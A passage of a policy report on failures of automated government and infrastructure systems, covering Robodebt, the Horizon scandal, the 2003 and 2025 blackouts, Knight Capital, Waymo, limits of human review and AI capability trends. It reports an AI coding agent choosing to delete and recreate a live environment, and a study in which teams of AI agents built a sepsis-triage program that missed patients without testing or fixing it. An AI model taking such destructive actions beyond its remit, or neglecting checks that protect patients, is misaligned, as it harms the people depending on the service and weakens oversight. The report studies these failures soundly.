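Erratic mistakes by an AI system could be harder to correct than mistakes that come from a single rule. Robodebt depended on one rule, so a single legal opinion could show that the scheme was unlawful, and the government could then identify and cancel the debts based on averaged income. Michigan had to review its fraud findings case by case. A government whose AI system made erratic mistakes would have to do the same, possibly for millions of decisions.

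The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publishing them would have exposed Robodebt's income averaging. It would help less with a language model, because nobody can tell from its billions of learned numbers how it will treat a particular claimant. Experts would have to test it on many cases.

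The reforms the government accepted should make it harder to hide legal advice from the cabinet. Carney believes they will guarantee that another Robodebt can't happen, which seems too confident, because Carney also describes the tiny share of people who got a hearing as an unsolved problem.

These cases fell far short of a catastrophe partly because governments can refund money, even if they can't undo a bankruptcy or a death. A system that allocated food or medicine would have no equivalent of a refund.

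### Newer systems

No newer AI system seems to have caused a well-documented failure of this size in benefits or health cover, but similar mistakes still happen. In 2025 Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. The records were incomplete, and some families who had only been on holiday had to show that they still lived in Britain. The authority had matched two sets of data, much as Australia had, so this case is also evidence about automation rather than AI.

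The program nH Predict estimates how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says it uses the program only as a guide, not to decide what to cover. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

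The families allege that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were overturned, but that patients appealed only about 0.2 percent of refusals. For every 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals, of which patients won about 180. If all the other refusals were correct, the overall error rate would be about 0.2 percent. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be about 90 percent. Appeals alone can't narrow that range, but an insurer or regulator could do so by having doctors review a few hundred refusals chosen at random, including ones nobody appealed.

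## Infrastructure failures that spread faster than operators can respond

Unlike false benefit debts, infrastructure failures can cause one another. The parts share a load, so a failure in one place changes the load on the others, often within seconds.

Suppose five identical power lines bring 390 megawatts into a city. Each carries 78 and can carry 100. If one fails, the other four carry 97.5 each and nobody in the city notices, but there is too little spare capacity left to survive a second failure. If a second line fails, the remaining three would have to carry 130 each, so they fail too and the city goes dark. Grid operators therefore try to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one line or power station. In 2003, North American rules gave them 30 minutes to restore that protection after a failure.

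### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the electricity company FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives this sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's computer model of the grid stops giving usable results. An analyst fixes it but forgets to turn its automatic updates back on |
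| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program freezes |
| 15:05 | A main line touches a tree and fails, at 44 percent of its limit |
| 15:32 | A second main line touches a tree and fails, at 88 percent |
| 15:41 | A third main line touches a tree and fails, at 93 percent |
| 15:39 to 16:05 | About a dozen smaller lines fail |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth main line disconnects, at more than 120 percent of its limit |
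| 16:13 | More than 500 generators at 265 power plants are out of action |

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to learn of failures, so when the alarms stopped they assumed nothing was wrong. A backup server took over the frozen alarm program and then failed too. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working. A neighbouring company phoned twice about a line that had briefly disconnected. The operators had no alarm for it and dismissed the report, much as officials in Malawi dismissed high maize prices because their statistics showed plenty of food. The operators began to understand the danger at about 15:42, after three main lines had failed. Their computers had been collecting accurate network measurements for most of that time.

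Until 16:05, the operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off some customers. The Task Force calculates that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand just before the fourth main line failed would have been enough, about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that were eventually lost. Before 15:41, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts would probably have kept the fourth line working. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators didn't try to do it by hand.

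After the fourth line disconnected, no one could have stopped the failures from spreading. Power lines have relays, devices that disconnect a line when its current is high and its voltage is low, which usually means a short circuit. A severe overload also causes high current and low voltage, so relays disconnected lines that had no short circuit. The power then moved to other lines and overloaded them. Most of the relays worked as designed and protected their own lines from damage, but together they spread the blackout from Ohio to New York within minutes.

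The blackout left some parts of the United States without power for four days, and estimates of its cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that it caused about 90 extra deaths from accidents and illness in New York City alone.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Operators had much less time to respond in the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

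Grid operators keep voltage within limits partly by managing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the network without doing useful work. Many power stations can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, as can large coils called shunt reactors. If a power station that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises, and other stations may then disconnect to protect their equipment.

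ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a collapse that took 24 seconds. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed a second later by 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

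At 12:32, Spain was using about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity. Staff switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was too low during a series of power swings. Operators' steps to calm the swings also raised the voltage. According to pv magazine, operators couldn't see in real time how much reactive power generators were failing to absorb or supply.

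Automatic systems cut off customers, but that couldn't stop a failure caused by high voltage, because cutting demand reduces the load on the lines and tends to push the voltage up further. The emergency measure that would have prevented the Ohio blackout was therefore useless in Spain. An AI controller could have switched the coils much faster than people did, but it would also have needed to recognise a kind of blackout that had never happened before in Europe.

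Restarting took hours because most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. Black-start plants can start without it, but ENTSO-E (2025) reports that two in Portugal succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. Operators finished restoring Portugal's main grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

The affected regions have about 55 million inhabitants. Officials reported eight deaths, half of them linked to makeshift sources of light, heat or power, such as candles and generators. But official counts can miss people who die because they can't get care. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths over three days than expected without a blackout, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. Over the full week, the increase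 in Spain was not clear either. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, although Anderson and Bell found no such pattern in New York.

Both blackouts were far below this report's threshold for a catastrophe, which is 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If costs grew in proportion to time, the 2003 blackout would have had to last 10 to 25 times as long to cost $100 billion in the United States. Costs and deaths would probably grow faster than that in a long blackout, as water pumps stopped and hospitals ran out of fuel for their generators. A cascade is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless something also prevents operators from restoring service.

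### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Software can act faster than its owners can respond, even when no physical network is involved. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, used an automated router to send its customers' orders to stock exchanges. In July 2012 the firm updated the router's code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had a function that the firm no longer used, and the new orders triggered it on 1 August.

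The old function couldn't tell when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC, the American financial regulator, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

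Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the firm's risk monitoring tool couldn't stop orders automatically when losses or positions grew too large. Stopping every order before looking for the fault would have been much cheaper, and customers could have used another broker in the meantime.

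AI caused none of these three failures. The software and protective equipment followed fixed rules, and people made the other decisions. These cases are evidence about what happens when a fast system goes wrong, but not about how often an AI controller would make mistakes.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, which makes failures hard to understand. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to another, with little slack to absorb it, so operators have little time to work out what is going wrong.

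Perrow warned that safety devices can make accidents more likely by adding complexity. The relays fit this argument, as does FirstEnergy's backup server, which failed after taking over the frozen program. Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage a system well if it was both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures.

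Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, which they called high-reliability organisations. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts describe how carriers follow a strict chain of command but let people with the relevant knowledge take charge when flying gets difficult. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flights if something looks unsafe. Crews also train constantly, and several people watch for the same mistakes.

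The Ohio blackout supports much of the Berkeley argument. The Task Force concluded that people could have prevented the blackout, and some of the remedies were simple, such as cutting back trees and installing a warning for failed alarms. Perrow's theory better fits the last seven minutes, when even an excellent crew could have done nothing. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always attribute a long safe record to luck.

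An AI controller could share some strengths of a high-reliability organisation, such as checking every measurement continuously, and might have noticed the failed lines in Ohio that the operators missed. But the regional coordinator's sophisticated model of the grid produced no usable results for much of that afternoon because it had the wrong status for certain lines. An AI system using the same data could have made similar mistakes.

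### AI agents with operational access

Grid companies commonly use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, while operators or fixed automatic rules do the switching. AI controls some other systems more directly. In 2018 Google announced that an AI system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. It calculated new settings every five minutes, and the local controls checked them against safety limits before applying them. Operators could switch back to the ordinary cooling rules at any time.

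No AI agent seems to have caused a well-documented failure of a large power grid or water system, but there have been smaller failures in cloud computing. In December 2025, an Amazon service that helps cloud customers manage their costs was down for 13 hours, mainly in China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blames user error and calls the AI's involvement a coincidence.

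The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon attributed the outage to badly configured access controls. It also quotes a senior Amazon employee who said engineers had let AI agents fix problems without intervening and had seen at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Both explanations could be true. If the reports are right, the agent chose a destructive repair and the access controls allowed it. Even if a person with the same access could have done the same damage, as Amazon argues, the company would still be responsible for giving an agent more freedom than it could use reliably. We can't estimate how often agents fail from these incidents without knowing how many repairs they completed safely.

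### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, provides a clearer example of a shared error. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered the same construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the DMV as calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

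If each car had an independent 1 percent chance of entering a closure by mistake, three cars in a row would all do so about once in a million times. Cars running the same software are much more likely to make the same mistake, because they react to the same cones in much the same way. A shared fault should also be easier to fix in every car at once, but Waymo's cars were still driving into closures almost six months after similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps.

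Waymo responded by stopping freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Its cars kept running on city streets. Passengers could take a slower route or another taxi, so the pause did little harm.

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. The company's own analyses have found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the cars are equally good on freeways, the suspension could lead to more injuries as passengers switch to cars with human drivers. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of the danger to people working in a closed lane.

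A ministry could face the same difficulty with an AI system that was usually better than its staff but made one serious mistake everywhere. It would have to weigh the system's benefits against the harm from that mistake. It might be best to stop only the affected part, as Waymo could because its freeway rides were easy to separate from the rest of its service.

### When stopping is dangerous too

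Stopping a faulty system is riskier when people need its service continuously. A ministry with grain in storage can suspend purchases for a few weeks, but a power grid has to match supply to demand every second. If the AI system that balances the grid stops, something else must take over almost immediately.

Manual controls are little use if there are too few people to operate them or if people can't operate them fast enough. Spain's operators were present and had the authority to connect more coils, but they couldn't switch them in time.

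A shutdown can also take away the information operators need to handle an emergency. At 15:42 on the day of the Ohio blackout, FirstEnergy's technicians discussed fully restarting the control system to bring back the alarms. The operators decided against it because the grid was already unstable, they didn't know how long a restart would take, and they would have had even less control until it finished. The technicians fully restarted the system early the next morning, which fixed the alarms. The operators' decision was reasonable given what they knew, even though the blackout began 24 minutes later.

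Finally, a service may be hard to restart. Portugal's black-start plants, which are meant to restart the grid after a blackout, still took several hours to start. An AI controller could make restarting harder if the computers it runs on, or the network connecting it to power stations, depended on the grid that had just failed.

These problems can make it sensible to keep using a system that everyone knows is faulty. Suppose an AI controller on a regional grid has a fault that engineers need ten days to find. While the controller runs, it causes small outages costing $2 million a day and carries a 1 percent daily chance of a blackout costing $2 billion. Over ten days, the chance of a blackout is about 10 percent, so the expected cost of leaving the controller on is about $210 million.

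If switching off the AI would certainly cause a $2 billion blackout, the operators should leave it on and accept the risk. If trained staff could run the grid without it for an extra $5 million a day, switching it off for ten days would cost $50 million and would clearly be better. Keeping enough trained staff costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so a government that adopted AI to cut costs would be tempted to let them go.

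## What human review catches and what it misses

Governments usually promise that a person will check an automated system's decisions, before or after they take effect. Green (2021), a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies mandating human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so the promise of review creates a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

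A useful reviewer has to notice when the machine is wrong, have the authority to overrule it, and leave its correct decisions alone. Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes but also overturns a share f of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

A reviewer who catches 60 percent of mistakes and wrongly overturns 2 percent of correct decisions can improve a mediocre system but make a good one worse, at least if all mistakes do equal harm. If the system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer removes 60 and adds 18, leaving 58. If it makes only 10, the reviewer removes 6 and adds about 20, leaving 24.

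### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems and overlook problems the systems fail to flag, as FirstEnergy's operators did when their alarms froze.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled at random as coming from a person or an AI, and asked them to set their own score. When the original score was too harsh, the experts' scores were on average 22 percent further from the correct one if the original was labelled as an AI's. The label made no clear difference when the original score was too lenient. This is worrying for benefit agencies, because a false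 debt is also a mistake on the harsh side.

People don't always defer to advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Training or a sense of accountability might explain the cadets' lower rate, but the two groups differed in many other ways.

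### Too little time or information

Reviewers who are willing to disagree with the system may also lack the time to find a reason to. Green, quoted by the Ford School (2025), points out that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule. If an AI system makes 20,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, an agency needs more than 400 full-time reviewers. An agency that bought the system to save money is unlikely to hire them.

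More time doesn't help if the case file lacks the information that would expose the mistake. In an experiment described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. One likely reason is that each refusal can look sensible by itself, while discrimination shows up only when many applicants are compared. A grain official who checks one district's quota would have the same difficulty noticing that a model overestimates every harvest by a fifth.

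Explaining an algorithm to reviewers may not help them catch its mistakes. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The researchers also mention British child welfare workers who did correct bad algorithmic advice.

Even reviewers who use a system's output may not use it as intended. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work. The predictions were meant to direct the caseworkers' effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment, though the caseworkers kept the final say. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but they did not shift their effort to those people.

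### Losing the skill to judge

Reviewers who stop doing a job themselves may become worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in examinations done without AI, this rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors began using an AI aid in other examinations.

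The study was observational, so patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the plausible range for the drop was still wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors learn from AI over time. It is therefore still unclear whether AI erodes skill in colonoscopy.

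AI can improve people's results while they use it and still leave them worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds some of its strongest evidence of benefit in colonoscopy. A ministry could guard against the loss of skill by having officials decide some cases without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether they were getting worse.

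### Assuming someone else is checking

Adding reviewers can make each one less careful. In a famous experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had participants overhear what sounded like a person having a seizure. As tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026) recounts, 85 percent helped when they thought nobody else could hear. Only 31 percent did when they thought four others could. If five people each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is

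1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84 percent

so five bystanders would be no better than one. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

AI agents can behave in a similar way. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some models worked alone, and others worked in teams of nine, with a manager dividing the job among eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

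Teams of agents built programs that were less safe than those built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower, which meant about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A ministry therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

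The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the safety gap on the sepsis task, although the link was weaker for news articles. Each programmer had finished its own part, but none was responsible for checking whether the whole program worked.

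Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the instructions emphasised safety, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better and raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points across the five models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

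Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already found a similar gap across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026). Both studies describe the gap as a failure of alignment, but by this report's definitions, failing to test the program is closer to incompetence. Because the goals conflicted, part of the gap may also come from choosing differently between cost and safety. The later study used only Claude models, so agents from other companies may behave differently.

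### The Horizon prosecutions

In Britain, managers and courts trusted a faulty accounting system over people's testimony for more than a decade. The system, Horizon, wasn't an AI system. The Post Office began installing it in branches in about September 1999, and bugs in it sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real and held the postmasters who ran the branches liable for them.

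The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, now part of Fujitsu, had known before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. Postmasters began complaining almost immediately, but the Post Office maintained what the inquiry calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate" and used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales until 2013. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands liable for losses. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

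The law made computer evidence hard to challenge. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that prosecutors once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that the computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. In 2025, the government asked whether that rule was still fit for purpose.

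To defend themselves, postmasters needed evidence of Horizon's bugs, and the Post Office held much of it. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate postmasters' claims or disclose known problems, and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof", much as Australia did with Robodebt. Each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, which would have made the next postmaster harder to believe.

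A system can be right nearly all the time and still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose there are 10,000 branches and 20 postmasters steal money in a year. If Horizon also shows a false shortfall at 0.5 percent of the honest branches, about 50 innocent postmasters will have shortfalls. Of the roughly 70 people with shortfalls, about 71 percent are innocent. A court that believes the software never shows a false shortfall will convict all 70.

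Horizon is strong evidence that several layers of human review can fail together, but it isn't a pure case of honest deference, because the Post Office withheld information that judges and juries needed. The inquiry may yet clarify who knew what, but its chair wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

### Where people and AI did better together

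A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had a much better result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also advised the radiologists.

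Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a negative result. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 percent.

Those percentages need careful reading because the total number of cancers includes both those found at screening and those that came to light before the next one. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which implies that it missed about 1.6 with AI and 1.8 without. That 12 percent drop in missed cancers could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from finding additional cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed the patient. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the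 extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and describes this as a genuine benefit.

The trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together. It didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and it can't show how well they would read scans if the AI stopped working.

Several features of mammography help people and AI work well together. A suspicious scan leads to further tests, and a biopsy can establish whether there is cancer independently of the AI. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, the convictions that seemed to confirm the system's accuracy depended on its own data. Feedback on missed cancers can take months or years, but doctors eventually diagnose most of them and researchers can count them.

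The task is also stable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. Tumours don't change in response to the software, as the reports of taxpayers and grain officials can. Finally, the researchers compared outcomes with those of women screened without AI, rather than assuming that the combination of radiologists and AI worked.

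### Which government decisions resemble mammography

Government decisions vary in how soon a mistake comes to light and whether anyone can confirm it independently.

| Decision | What would reveal a mistake | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a tax return to payroll records | The employer's records | Days or weeks |
| Choosing which bridges to inspect | Engineers' findings, including at bridges chosen at random | Weeks or months |
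| Accusing someone of benefit fraud | An investigation, often only if the person appeals | Months, or never |
| Setting a grain quota | An independent measure of the harvest and of food in the villages | Months |
| Raising the pension age | Nothing definite, because nobody sees the alternative | Decades |

Routine tax checks are the closest to mammography, because there are many similar cases and staff can establish the right answer in a sample of them. Bridge inspections are similar only if engineers also visit some bridges that the AI rated safe. Otherwise nobody learns about the dangerous ones it missed. A screening programme would likewise look better than it was if nobody counted the cancers found later.

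Agencies could investigate a random sample of fraud accusations, and insurers could do the same with refusals of care. This could make these decisions more like mammography, where follow-up can show whether a reading was right. Michigan's false fraud findings showed that human involvement alone isn't enough.

Decisions about grain quotas, emergency imports and economic policy are very different from mammography, because similar cases are rare and people react to the decisions. A skilled official may still spot a bad forecast, but the government will have little evidence of how often that happens.

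Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of human oversight works, and then put their case to democratic review, before they adopt an algorithm. Few organisations do this now. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the grading experiment says that whether oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

An agency can easily test how well reviewers check routine decisions by adding known mistakes to their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. A grain ministry could test its officials on forecasts from past years, but they may remember how those harvests turned out, and the next bad forecast may be wrong for a new reason.

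## Whether more capable AI makes the risk smaller

Whether reviewers can catch serious mistakes matters much less if AI systems stop making them, and there is a good argument that they soon will. AI competence is rising quickly, so ordinary progress should gradually eliminate failures of competence. Misaligned goals would then be the lasting danger, because a system with the wrong goals becomes more dangerous as it improves.

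### How fast AI is improving

The research organisation METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which makes them ten times longer each year:

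2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

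Forecasting is closer to what a grain ministry does, and AI has improved quickly there too. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems also did much worse than the team of the best ten, so a ministry would need to choose its forecaster carefully.

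Some observers think AI already forecasts as well as the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes a company founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This is weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money are less likely to tell such stories. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is more cautious despite working with a company that builds AI forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now considers it close. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, although it is still sometimes overconfident or misapplies probability.

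However, contest organisers can establish the answers to their questions, while a ministry may never learn how large the harvest really was. De Neufville also points out that a probability alone isn't enough to decide what to do. A ministry that knows the chance of a bad harvest still has to decide how much grain to store and whose share to cut.

### From half the time to nearly always

A ministry can't use a system that sets quotas correctly half the time. Working out how long a task the same system could complete more reliably requires an assumption about how it fails. The simplest is that it has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then complete a task that takes a person t hours with probability

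0.5^(t / 27)

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

This looks bad for AI administration, but if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, in about 22 months the model's successors will complete 27-hour tasks 99 percent of the time.

The assumption makes sense if a long task is a chain of equally risky steps and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that the assumption fitted METR's early results fairly well. It makes less sense if an agent can notice and fix its mistakes, or if some tasks include a step that the model can never do.

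Later results fit a constant failure rate poorly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. With a constant failure rate, it should have succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of almost four hours, or 1.7 hours if its horizon was only 5.3 hours. In early 2026, no model succeeded that often on tasks longer than about 1 hour and 10 minutes. If the odds of failure instead rise with a power of task length, a curve fitted to the 12-hour and 70-minute results implies that a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute.

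Task length may also be a poor guide to reliability on short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. The 23-minute figure falls in that range, so a tiny change in reliability could move it to 2 or 30 minutes. A ministry would learn more by measuring failures on its own work.

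A government's own work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent success, estimated from benchmark scores, with figures that AI companies published about their internal work. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. They were extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a government choosing a system by its test results.

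### More trust brings more authority

Greater reliability can also lead a government to delegate more. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1 percent wrong, which is 10 mistakes. Its successor makes mistakes a tenth as often, so the government gives it 100 times as many decisions:

100,000 × 0.1% = 100 mistakes a day

If an AI becomes ten times less likely to err on each decision but makes a hundred times as many decisions, it makes ten times as many mistakes. The total can't keep growing like this for long. If the failure rate per hour of work is constant, an AI that can complete tasks ten times longer fails a tenth as often per hour. That improvement now takes about a year, so for the number of mistakes to keep rising, a government would have to expand the AI's work more than tenfold every year, and it would soon run out of work to hand over.

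The calculation also leaves out the officials who used to make those decisions. If they got 2 percent of the additional 99,000 decisions wrong, they made 1,980 mistakes a day, compared with the AI's 99. For routine decisions of equal importance, the AI's growing authority is a weak reason to expect more harm.

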